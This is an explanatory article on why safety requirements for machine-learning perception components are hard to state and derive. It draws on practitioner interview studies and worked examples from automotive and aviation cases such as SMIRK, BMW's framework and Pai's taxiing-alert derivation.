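# Why safety requirements for machine learning components are hard to state: what practitioners report

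## What is a safety requirement for a machine learning component?

A machine learning (ML) component is a part of a larger system, and it learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Such components detect road users for cars, read medical scans and guide robots. A safety requirement states what the component must do, or must never do, for the whole system to be safe. Engineers need one wherever a wrong output could hurt someone. They have long written safety requirements for brakes, flight controls and reactor shutdown systems. In interviews, data scientists and engineers say that the requirements for ML components are often vague or missing, or that nobody knows who should write them.

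### From a hazard to a tested part

Safety engineering starts from harm, which means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A car whose brakes do not respond is in a hazardous state, even if the road ahead is empty. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Someone therefore has to choose what rate of failure is acceptable in a safe system. The National Academies committee considers this choice difficult because it requires a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and because the answer can differ for the same aircraft in commercial and military use, for example.

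The committee describes current practice in eight steps. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and devise a mitigation for it. They then write the safety requirements, including how they will test each one. Next, they design and build the system to meet those requirements, and check the result. The seventh step is to maintain and monitor the system in operation, and the last is certification and its documents.

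The safety goal is at the top of this chain. It names the harm that the whole system must avoid, often with a tolerated rate. For example, *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) requires a lane-centring function to keep the car within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or fewer than one failure in 100 million hours of driving. Engineers divide a goal like this among the parts of the system until each component has its own safety requirements. A component's specification is the full set of statements that engineers build and judge it against.

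Textbooks draw the development process as a V. Requirements get finer down the left arm, from system to subsystem to component. Engineers build the component at the bottom, then work up the right arm, testing each level against the requirement at the same height on the left. This testing includes verification, which checks whether the engineers built what the specification demands, and validation, which checks whether what they specified serves its safety purpose. The V-model emphasizes the left arm because an error in a requirement is much easier to fix before anyone has built on it. If a requirement is missing, engineers have nothing to compare the corresponding test result to.

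Two standards apply the idea to cars. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, such as when a broken cable cuts off the camera input to the emergency brake. Its four integrity levels, from A to D, set how strict the requirements and safety measures for a given part must be, with D the strictest. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the specification or performance of a function is insufficient. For example, the camera and computer may both work as designed, but the software still mistakes a person in a dark coat for a shadow. Much of the worry about ML components concerns this second kind of hazard. Since ISO 21448 lists an insufficient specification among the causes of hazards, a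 missing requirement can itself create a hazard.

### What changes when the component learns

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised learning, the usual form of training, as follows. Developers collect *n* pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an input such as an image and each *y* is a label such as "pedestrian". They assume that some unknown function *f* produced the labels, so that *y* = *f*(*x*). Training adjusts the parameters of a second function, *h*, until it closely matches *f* on these examples, and developers hope it will also do so on new inputs. Nobody writes *f* down, whereas in conventional software the specification would describe it and a programmer would implement it.

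Often nobody can write a clear safety requirement for a machine learning (ML) component. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers turn to ML for vision because they cannot specify the task clearly, and the same difficulty stops them from writing clear requirements. An image of 752 by 480 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of more than a million numbers. A rule for detecting pedestrians would have to say which of these lists show a person on foot.

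How deep this difficulty goes is open to dispute. In a literature survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. They cite a position paper, *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, in which Rahimi and colleagues (2019) describe the concept as hard to specify and propose a method for doing it. The milder wording seems closer to the truth. It is easy to describe pedestrians by properties such as height and walking speed, but hard to express those properties in terms of pixels.

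The National Academies committee draws a stronger conclusion from the same facts. It writes that each component in a traditional design has a written functional specification, whereas the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Such a specification can never be complete, because no one can collect every possible input. For inputs between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get an output between their labels. The committee adds that some ML algorithms have difficulty meeting this assumption.

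Errors are also normal in a learned component. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the committee counts an error rate of 5 per cent as excellent, while existing standards for safety-critical software are meant to enable failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a share of images and the other a rate of system failure, but no plausible conversion would close the gap. The committee concludes that statistical learning alone will not close it and that the rest of the system has to be designed to allow for uncertain perception. Requirements writers therefore cannot use the simplest sentence, "the component shall never miss a pedestrian", unless the team is prepared to see it broken.

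### One pedestrian detector and six statements about it

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the requirements, data and safety argument for SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator and that its makers say should never be used in a real vehicle. A radar detects an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and object keep their present motion. If that time is under four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which determines whether the object is a pedestrian. Before the car brakes, a runtime monitor rejects images that do not resemble the training data. A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a component in operation and reacts when some condition is broken.

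The team's analysis identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. Reducing one hazard tends to increase the other, because a network that reports pedestrians on weaker evidence will miss fewer people but cause more ghost braking. Borg and colleagues covered both hazards with one requirement for the whole system, which must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They then gave the learned component one requirement for the "if" and another for the "only if".

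All of this holds only within SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. An ODD typically lists road types, weather and light. SMIRK's is very narrow: single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, speeds up to 70 km/h, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. The ODD sets the conditions under which the requirements apply and testers test the system. Something or someone also has to notice when the car leaves the ODD. The National Academies committee warns that a learned component given this task will make errors of its own.

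A narrow ODD removes many, but not all, edge cases, which are rare or ambiguous situations outside the bulk of the data. For example, SMIRK's designers limited its detector to upright people, so it is not required to recognise a person lying on the road.

The table gives six statements for a detector of this kind. The last three come almost unchanged from Borg and colleagues, and the second closely follows theirs. The goal and the property are illustrations based on SMIRK, whose own top-level requirement does not specify a tolerated rate.

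| Kind of statement | Version for the pedestrian detector | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | The car shall not strike a pedestrian whom timely braking would have spared, more often than a tolerated rate per hour of driving. | The whole car |
| Safety requirement | When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, the detector shall identify it if it is a pedestrian. | One component |
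| Safety property | In every run of five consecutive images that show an upright pedestrian within 80 m, the detector reports the pedestrian in at least four, each time within 50 cm of the true position. | Every input the property covers |
| Performance target | The detector shall identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%. | A score over a dataset |
| Data requirement | The data shall include crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 m to 100 m. | The contents of a dataset |
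| Annotation requirement | Each box around a pedestrian shall contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. | The labels |

The safety goal does not mention cameras or networks, and the car could meet it with better brakes or a lower top speed. The safety requirement is about one component, but it still leaves the technology open. Paterson and colleagues insist that a requirement at this stage should express what the system needs from the component, independent of any ML technology or metric. The only number in Borg and colleagues' requirement is the four-second threshold. They took it from an earlier pedestrian detection system whose architecture SMIRK follows, then checked it against braking distances at different speeds. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 78 metres in four seconds, close to the 80 metres given further down the table.

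A safety property is a safety requirement precise enough for a test or a proof to decide whether it holds. "Identify pedestrians" leaves out how often, how soon and how exactly, and the property specifies all three. SMIRK's version allows misses beyond the limit in one sequence out of a hundred. Without that allowance, a single bad half-second of video would be enough to violate the property, and a learned detector would probably fail it somewhere. Testing can find such a counterexample but cannot show that none exists. That would take formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system satisfies the property for every allowed input. The proof would need a precondition (which inputs the property covers) and a postcondition (what must then be true of the outputs), both in mathematical form.

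The performance target looks similar but has a different purpose. It is a required score on a measure computed over a dataset. Three measures appear often, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins define them from four counts: true positives (TP, pedestrians the detector reports), false negatives (FN, pedestrians it misses), false positives (FP, reports of a pedestrian where there is none) and true negatives (TN, correct reports of no pedestrian).

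- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
- Precision is the share of reported pedestrians that are real: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports: TP / (TP + FN).

None of the three shows which cases go wrong. A detector that just meets the 93% target may give 70 wrong answers in 1,000. If these are spread singly across many sequences, the car can often recover at the next image. If they are 70 consecutive images of one person walking towards the car, the detector, at SMIRK's ten images per second, misses that person for seven seconds, which is longer than the four seconds the car has to respond.

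Data requirements specify what the training or test data must contain, in what amount and variety. Annotation requirements specify what human labellers must mark and how. Neither describes the detector's behaviour, and a team can fully satisfy the data requirements and still train a poor detector. For SMIRK, a script produced the boxes from the pedestrian positions in the simulator. For images of real roads, people draw the boxes, and their labels define the right answers in both training and testing.

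In SMIRK, training examples replaced only part of the written specification. Borg and colleagues wrote twelve requirements for their learned component and twenty for its data, so it is possible to write such requirements. The examples supplied what the requirements did not, which was a description of what a pedestrian looks like. The effort was still considerable. The team followed a method developed by Paterson and colleagues that calls for 34 separate pieces of documentation and evidence, and this was for one component, one pedestrian and constant good weather.

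### What an interview study can establish

In their research, Borg and colleagues aimed to write everything down. Companies have deadlines, suppliers and inherited datasets, and they seldom publish their specifications, so most of what outsiders know about their practice comes from interviews.

In a typical study, researchers interview between ten and a few dozen practitioners, asking each a prepared set of open questions with room to follow up. They transcribe the recordings and usually apply thematic analysis, in which they attach a short code, such as "unclear data requirement", to each relevant passage, compare the codes across interviews, and group them into broader themes. Often two or more researchers code the same material and settle their disagreements, so that a theme does not depend on one person's reading.

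Interviews are good for finding out which problems exist. If an engineer describes in detail how a project went ahead without any agreed requirement on its data, then this happened at least once, and the account may include causes that a questionnaire would not have covered. Interviews also record how people explain their problems, which matters here because the explanations differ between professions.

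Interview studies cannot show how common a problem is. Researchers find participants through their own contacts and partner companies, and the people who agree to talk may be those with the most to complain about. If eight out of ten interviewees mention vague requirements, it does not follow that 80 per cent of companies have them. The other two may have the same problem but not have thought of it that day. Interviewees' explanations are also limited by what they can see of the project. A data scientist and a safety engineer can sincerely blame each other's teams, and researchers cannot tell from the transcripts alone who is right.

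## Why is it hard to derive requirements on the model from a safety goal?

A safety goal applies to a whole car or aircraft, and someone has to work out from it what the learned component must do. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) explain what this derivation has to achieve, using the example of a car that brakes when a learned detector reports a pedestrian. The goal *R* is that the car avoids collisions with pedestrians, *S* is the specification of the system, and *D* is the set of assumptions about its surroundings, such as that pedestrians are visible. The derivation succeeds if *S* guarantees *R* wherever *D* holds, written *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*. A learned component weakens both premises, because much of *S* exists only as training data and much of *D* is implicit in the images that the team happened to collect.

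### What builders of perception systems reported

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) asked people who build perception systems how they handle this step. A perception system is the software that turns camera, radar and laser signals into a description of the road. Between December 2021 and April 2022, the researchers interviewed 19 people from five companies in seven sessions, each lasting one and a half to two hours. They describe all seven as group interviews, although two had a single participant. The participants included product owners, system architects, ML engineers, data scientists and a safety engineer. The researchers recruited them through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts. At least three researchers coded each transcript, and a new group checked the codes. About 20 people,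 many of them interviewees, then discussed the findings at a workshop.

Habibullah and colleagues counted how many interviews and participants touched on each theme concerning requirements:

| Theme | Interviews (of 7) | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements breakdown | 7 | 17 (89%) |
| Requirements specification | 7 | 13 (68%) |
| Operational design domain | 7 | 12 (63%) |
| Scenarios and edge cases | 6 | 11 (58%) |
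| Traceability | 4 | 7 (37%) |

The count in the top row is less informative than what the participants said about breakdown. Early in each interview, the researchers showed a diagram of a chain that runs from data quality through annotation and model accuracy to the quality of the driving function, and asked how requirements at one end relate to requirements at the other. After that question, it was to be expected that breakdown would come up in every interview, as it did.

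Some participants still break requirements down in the traditional way. One starts from a top requirement, such as not colliding with an object more than once in a billion hours, sketches an architecture that could achieve it, and divides the requirement among smaller and smaller pieces. Another splits the problem because nobody can work on all of it at once. A third values keeping the levels separate because what the function must do could stay the same for 100 years while the technology at lower levels changes.

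One participant rejected the approach of working down the V-model because, in their view, no set of requirements could describe everything a self-driving car does. Their team starts from a rough aim, such as a route the car should drive, builds some algorithms, and learns through testing how it wants the car to behave.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The participant who gave the billion-hour figure was breaking down a single prohibition, while the objector was talking about the car's complete behaviour. A team can divide a tolerated collision rate among components without describing how the car should act at every junction. Another participant said that classic methods still work for every part of the system except the black box. Habibullah and colleagues did not report which participant held which job, to protect their anonymity, so readers cannot tell whether the disagreement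 follows professions or companies.

Participants found the last part of the chain, from the function to the data, harder than the first. One could roughly estimate from a function's requirements how accurate the perception system needed to be, but could not say how precise the annotations had to be, because that depends on how the software works. The developers had to work that out, and the participant said that with so many translations "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another attributed the difficulty to the enormous input space. A third could write objectively measurable requirements on image sharpness, but found that sharpness does not translate linearly into model performance.

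The remark that most undermines breaking a safety goal down into requirements for each part came from a participant who said that with ML, a small deviation in sensor calibration or annotation can lead to the complete degradation of the system. Engineers normally divide the tolerated error among the parts, which works as long as a slightly worse part makes the whole system only slightly worse. If a small error can ruin the whole system, nobody can say in advance how much error is safe to allow in each part.

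Engineers face the same difficulty in the opposite direction, when they try to trace a failure back to the requirement, module or dataset responsible for it. One participant said that when the finished function misses its targets, it is not easy to find the module at fault, and that each module may work properly on its own while the combination behaves strangely. Participants wanted traceability links to cover datasets and scenarios as well as code. Two participants also said that clients sometimes bring a precise, well-written specification that turns out to be impossible to meet with the data they supply.

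### Working from scenarios and operating conditions

Many teams work from scenarios when they cannot derive requirements from the goal. A scenario is a specific course of events under given conditions, such as a child crossing from the left in the rain. One participant described deriving high-level requirements from a database of scenarios recorded in real traffic, because the classic process had become too hard. Others start with rough requirements and refine them after seeing how the car behaves in simulation or on the road.

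Participants also described the limits of this approach. One asked how anybody would measure the scenarios' coverage of child pedestrians, whether by the children's size in the image, the conditions around them, or the variety of children. Another expected cars to encounter unpredicted situations that human drivers handle well but neural networks would not. Dangerous edge cases are hard to collect safely on real roads, so teams also lack the data to simulate them realistically. This gap is serious when the goal is one collision in a billion hours, because a team near that goal has already dealt with the common situations and most of the remaining risk probably lies in rare ones.

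Bennaceur and colleagues describe a procedure for deriving written requirements from test failures. In a driving simulator, a program generates scenarios from a formal grammar of pedestrian sizes, clothing, crossing directions and weather, and searches for cases in which the car fails to brake. It found such failures with children, with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. For each failure, the team can change the system (for example, by retraining the detector), restate the requirement, or narrow the assumptions. Bennaceur and colleagues narrow the assumptions for extreme fog, which they take as a sign that nobody had properly stated the limits of the intended conditions. They do not claim that the search finds every failure. It varies only the features someone thought to put into the grammar, so it cannot find failures involving a mobility scooter until a person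 adds one.

Narrowing the assumptions means changing the ODD. The ODD came up in all seven Swedish interviews, and participants regarded it as part of the requirements. They found it hard to specify how a car should detect that it has entered or left its ODD, because this needs further requirements on what the car must detect and how accurately. They also wanted a standard for describing ODDs.

An earlier case study, *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022), shows why. The 13 people interviewed about how they define an ODD all accepted the usual definition, but all said that there was no standard format for one. Seven worked for suppliers that sell directly to carmakers, four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration.

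The interviewees did not agree on where to begin. One described starting with a use case, a short account of what the function should do, then exploring where it would take place and deriving the ODD from that. Another described starting with an ODD, choosing use cases that fit it, and adjusting both until they matched. Either order can work, but in the second the team fits the ODD to what the system turns out to be able to do, and then has to adjust the safety goal to match.

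Interviewees also had no accepted way to argue that an ODD was complete. Phrases such as "in good weather conditions" had no agreed meaning. Teams did not record their assumptions about the surroundings as assumptions, so developers could not tell them from facts, and the developers were often absent when others defined the conditions. Because of this uncertainty, some teams began with a very strict ODD and widened it only after proving safety for each small extension, which could make development slow and the system overcautious. Heyn and colleagues checked these themes with a focus group of four interviewees and kept those that a simple majority supported. This is a weak check, although all 13 interviewees complained about the lack of a standard.

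The derivation relies on how often a car meets a pedestrian and how often the detector misses one, and each rate applies only to a particular set of conditions. If two teams define good weather differently, they will also interpret a miss rate in good weather differently.

### One collision in a billion hours

Even with a perfectly defined ODD, the performance a model needs to meet the safety goal depends on whether its misses are isolated or consecutive, which a per-image score doesn't measure. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the goal, which is close to the one quoted in the interviews.

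Suppose a safety goal allows a car to hit a pedestrian at most once in a billion hours, and that once an hour the car meets a pedestrian it would hit if it didn't brake. Each encounter gives the detector five images, and the car stops in time unless the detector misses the pedestrian in all five. The detector may therefore miss all five in at most one encounter in a billion, a probability of 10⁻⁹. Tests show that it misses a pedestrian in 1% of images.

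With the same miss rate of 0.01 per image, a car can meet the safety goal or fall far short of it, depending on how correlated the misses are. If they are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, and the car is ten times safer than the goal requires. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector sees a given person in all five images or in none, the probability is 0.01. The car would then hit someone every 100 hours on average, which is ten million times as often as the goal allows.

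Real detectors fall in between. Let *r* be the probability that the detector misses a person in one image, given that it missed the same person in the previous image. The probability of five consecutive misses is then 0.01 × *r*⁴.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss (*r*) | Probability of five misses | One collision in about |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion hours |
| 1.8% | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion hours |
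| 50% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,600 hours |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 10⁻² | 100 hours |

The car meets the goal only if a miss raises the chance of another from 1% to no more than about 1.8%. This is very unlikely for images taken a fraction of a second apart, because a person wearing a dark coat in one image is still wearing it in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues more generally that successes and failures persist over time because the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. It gives the example of a car that a laser scanner probably missed because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb the beam.

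A requirement on the model therefore has to apply to sequences of images. SMIRK's safety property does, but it does not limit how many of the breaches it tolerates may be five misses in a row, and that number determines whether the imaginary car here meets its goal.

### Two derivations that engineers have carried out

A top-down breakdown is difficult, but BMW has taken one all the way to a product. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the framework behind the company's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. According to the paper, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a risk target for the vehicle into verifiable performance for the components but is vague about how to do it, and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer guidance document on AI in road vehicles, is written as if this had already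 been done. A participant in the Swedish interviews similarly complained that ISO 26262 leaves no room for statistical statements and requires a product to always be correct.

The BMW framework assigns each hazardous scenario a share of the tolerated injury rate and uses the relation

injury rate = scenario rate × *p*(failure) × *p*(collision) × *p*(injury),

where each probability assumes that the event before it has happened. Werling and colleagues illustrate it with a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, using simplified numbers. The scenario occurs once in 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. Without a reaction the car is certain to collide, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the team allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or once in two million encounters.

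Showing by testing that a system is this reliable would take about two million encounters without a failure, which is infeasible for such a rare event. When a derived number cannot be met, the team can change the product instead. In another example, they advise against offering automatic lane changes because the sensors could not plausibly meet the required failure rate. For the stopped vehicle, they divide the work among a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, each with its own neural network, and the car brakes if at least two of the three signal it to. One of the Swedish participants had described the same strategy as a way to get "reasonable requirements on every perception component".

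The gain can be large. In another example, the three sensors miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times in 1,000 encounters. The estimated probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and reaching that estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes the sensors fail independently. This is more plausible for different kinds of sensor than for consecutive images from one camera, and the team trains the three networks on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. The estimate still depends heavily on the assumption. If some condition blinded two sensors together in one encounter out of 10,000, it would contribute about nine times the estimated risk, and a test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal it. The team's framework therefore includes a separate analysis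 of dependent failures.

BMW's example stops at the sensor channel. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) continues down to the individual image and the size of the test set. Pai considers only the part of an aircraft emergency braking system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network detects the sign in camera images. Because the pilot remains the main safeguard, a failure of the alert counts as minor, and aviation rules allow it a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to calculate the learned component's share, which is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

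The next step is to calculate how many images the network gets. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres during the three seconds a pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking. The network has to find the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves it roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which it processes 12 images. A simple rule confirms the sign if the network has reported it in any six or more of them.

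The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If it misses each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of failure is

*P*(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches the tolerated 2 × 10⁻⁴ at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that overlooks every tenth image can thus be good enough, because the goal is modest and the rule forgives up to six misses.

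Pai also derives the number of test images from the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. Half the gap, 0.012, is the largest error ε that the measured miss rate may have. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ if there are at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent samples. With δ = 0.001, this gives 26,393 images. The safety goal therefore leads to a requirement on data, but only on its amount. The images must also be representative of the airports where the system will operate, and the formula can't be used to identify such images.

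Pai acknowledges that consecutive images of the same sign are not independent, but replies that independence is assumed only to define the requirements and that engineers must verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences. This is a fair defence of the top-level requirement, that the component must fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, but not of the requirement on single images. If the network detected each sign in either all 12 images or none, it could satisfy the per-image limit of 0.1 and still fail to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the tolerated rate. Pai calls the derived requirements the tolerable worst case, but the per-image limit assumes independent misses, which are a favourable case.

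The safety argument would then have to rely on verification on real sequences. Showing a failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without failure, which is laborious but conceivable. By the same reasoning, the imaginary car with its limit of 10⁻⁹ would need three billion encounters.

Pai's derivation is also limited to situations in which a sign is present, so it leaves out false alarms. Pai says this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. The derivation assumes a working camera and no objects that resemble the sign. Its result also depends on the choice of probability distribution. According to Pai, an earlier analysis of the same braking system used a different distribution and arrived at a permitted miss rate of 0.19, nearly twice as high.

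Still, the derivation addresses part of the difficulty the Swedish participants reported. It shows that an engineer can get from a function to a rough accuracy requirement, and it makes each assumption explicit so that others can dispute it. It does not cover how precise the annotations must be, which gave the participants the most trouble.

### Why a derived requirement does not stay valid

Each number in such a derivation depends on the others. If engineers replace the camera on Pai's aircraft with one that delivers more images per second, the 12 changes, and so do the confirmation rule, the permitted miss rate and the number of test images. One of the Swedish participants said that requirements at any level should reflect the team's current best interpretation, and that they change whenever the team learns something new.

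In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied requirements debt, their term for requirements that have become incomplete, inconsistent or outdated and that someone will have to repair later, usually at a higher cost. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners from the car industry and three researchers for about an hour each. They sorted more than 800 passages from the interviews into themes.

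The first cause Saeeda and Abraham describe is retraining. Developers retrain a model on new data and its behaviour changes, but the written requirements and acceptance criteria still describe the old version. They call this semantic drift. Tests also fall behind, because new versions arrive faster than the team can validate them. A model can score better after retraining and still be less safe. In the collision example, suppose retraining halves the miss rate from 1% to 0.5%, but a miss now follows a miss in 5% of cases. If the old model's misses were independent, the risk of a collision has risen from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 30 times the limit, although the miss rate alone would show an improvement.

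A better camera or laser scanner also changes the resolution, range or field of view that other requirements depend on. Engineers then have to recalibrate the software that combines the sensors, and if they postpone this, the combined picture becomes less reliable. Rules change too. An engineering manager recalled that at first there was only Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but now each country has begun to fine-tune the tests. A supplier then has to maintain several versions of the same requirements, and any change to the model affects all of them. Another interviewee said that risk analysis gives different scores as its tools and methods evolve. The safety goal itself can therefore change even when the car does not.

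The evidence is stronger for the changes than for the debt. Most of the quotations Saeeda and Abraham print describe new software, sensors or tests. The researchers largely inferred that these changes leave documents outdated, although they report that participants also described postponed validation and gaps in documentation. They did not inspect any company's requirements or measure how far these lagged behind. They count 13 companies, but their list of interviewees names only 11, with two people each from Volvo and Zenseact. The mechanism is plausible and fits the arithmetic, but how much debt a typical project carries is unknown.

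One ML engineer said the main requirement on a new version of the model was that any regression "is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This rule is sensible for choosing between two versions, but it compares each version only with the one before. A detector could therefore get a little worse at recognising children with every release and still pass each time, as long as it improved at something the team considered more important.

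## Why do performance targets take the place of safety properties?

A team that cannot derive a requirement from the safety goal still has to decide when its model is good enough, and often does so by setting a target score. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) is an early description of this practice, based on interviews of about an hour each with four data scientists. Two worked in research, a third on improving the user experience in cars, and the fourth on credit risk in finance. Either Vogelsang or Borg coded each transcript, and the other checked the codes.

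The data scientist from the car sector, who had more than 20 years of experience, said, "I consider predictive power as functional requirement." Predictive power is how well a model's predictions match the right answers. In conventional software, a functional requirement states what the program must do, such as lock the doors above a certain speed. This data scientist used a required score instead. They also insisted that a project needs clear requirements to succeed, above all a specified evaluation metric, so they saw a target as a clear requirement rather than a way to avoid one.

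Customers could give only limited help choosing the target because, the same interviewee said, they "don't understand the performance measures". Another interviewee said data scientists need the skills to help a client set reasonable targets, including an understanding of the client's field. Vogelsang and Borg concluded that data scientists were making most of the decisions in such projects, often to improve the model.

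A customer could easily choose the wrong metric. One interviewee described a model that looks for errors in a dataset in which 10% of the items are wrong. A program that always answers "no error" would have 90% accuracy on this dataset, but its recall would be zero because it never finds an error. The interviewee therefore recommended recall for this task.

The second example concerns a model that picks out women between 20 and 40, who make up 15% of the population. Its precision is 60%, meaning that 60 of every 100 people it selects belong to the group. Random selection would find only 15 per 100, so the model does 60/15 = 4 times better than chance, a factor data scientists call the lift. The interviewee preferred lift because a customer might find 60% precision disappointing, as most people do not realise that precision depends on how common the group is. But a pedestrian detector with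 a high lift could still be useless, because lift does not measure how many members of the group a model misses. In a population of 1,000 that includes 150 women between 20 and 40, a model that selects ten people and gets six right also has a lift of 4, but it misses 144 of the women.

Vogelsang and Borg interviewed only four data scientists, did not describe any of them as working on safety, and left requirements for safety-critical uses to a later study. Their interviews are good evidence of how data scientists think about requirements, but we have to examine the performance targets themselves to know whether they can also serve as safety properties.

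### What an average leaves out

A safety property covers every input that meets its precondition, whereas a score is an average over the inputs that a team collected. This average usually gives every error of the same kind the same weight. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which SMIRK's team followed, gives the example of a 40 mph speed sign. Reading it as 70 mph is more dangerous than reading it as 30 mph, but each counts as one wrong answer.

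The same is true of a pedestrian detector. Suppose a team tests two detectors on 1,000 images, each showing one pedestrian. The numbers are invented.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Images | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 80 m | 600 | 70 (11.7%) | 0 |
| Under 50 m | 400 | 0 | 70 (17.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 70 |

Both detectors have a recall of 93%. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road, so it can still stop if detector A misses someone at 60 metres and finds them at 50. If a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 6 metres. It covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, which is enough time for three images at SMIRK's rate of ten per second. Detector A finds the child in the first image, but detector B may miss the child in all three.

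In some encounters, Detector B lets the car start braking earlier, because it finds a person standing in the road as soon as they are within 80 metres. Which detector is safer depends on how often people appear at short range, which recall doesn't measure.

This can be written as a formula. Divide all encounters into situations *s*, and let *m*ₛ be the detector's miss rate in each. Let *q*ₛ be the situation's share of the test images, *p*ₛ how often a car meets it on the road, and *c*ₛ the probability that a miss injures someone. Then

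1 − recall = Σ *q*ₛ *m*ₛ, while injury rate = Σ *p*ₛ *c*ₛ *m*ₛ.

Higher recall guarantees a lower injury rate only if *q*ₛ is proportional to *p*ₛ *c*ₛ, meaning that the team collected test images in proportion to the danger of each situation. Teams rarely know *c*ₛ, and they often collect the images that are easiest to get.

A detector's precision depends on the share of test images that contain a pedestrian. For example, a detector might find 90% of pedestrians and make a false report in 1% of images without one. In a test set of 10,000 images, half of them with a pedestrian, it makes 4,500 correct reports and 50 false ones, so its precision is 98.9%. If the same detector is used on a road where only 1% of images show a pedestrian, it makes 90 correct reports and 99 false ones in 10,000 images, and its precision falls to 47.6%.

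SMIRK's test data show how much a score can depend on a choice that does not appear in the requirement, in this case the share of test images without a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues measured false reports per image. Without its runtime monitor, the detector made 444 false reports in 105,588 images within 80 metres, a rate of 0.42%. However, only 4,095 of these images, about 4%, had no pedestrian, and nearly all the false reports came from cones and spheres in them. The detector therefore made about one false report for every ten images without a pedestrian. If half the test images had lacked a pedestrian, the overall rate would have been about 5%. The monitor, when used, did reject all the cones and spheres.

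A test set can also be wrong altogether. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees recalled models that did well during development but were useless in operation. The client had also used the data to monitor the staff who entered it, so the staff had entered whatever the incentive system rewarded.

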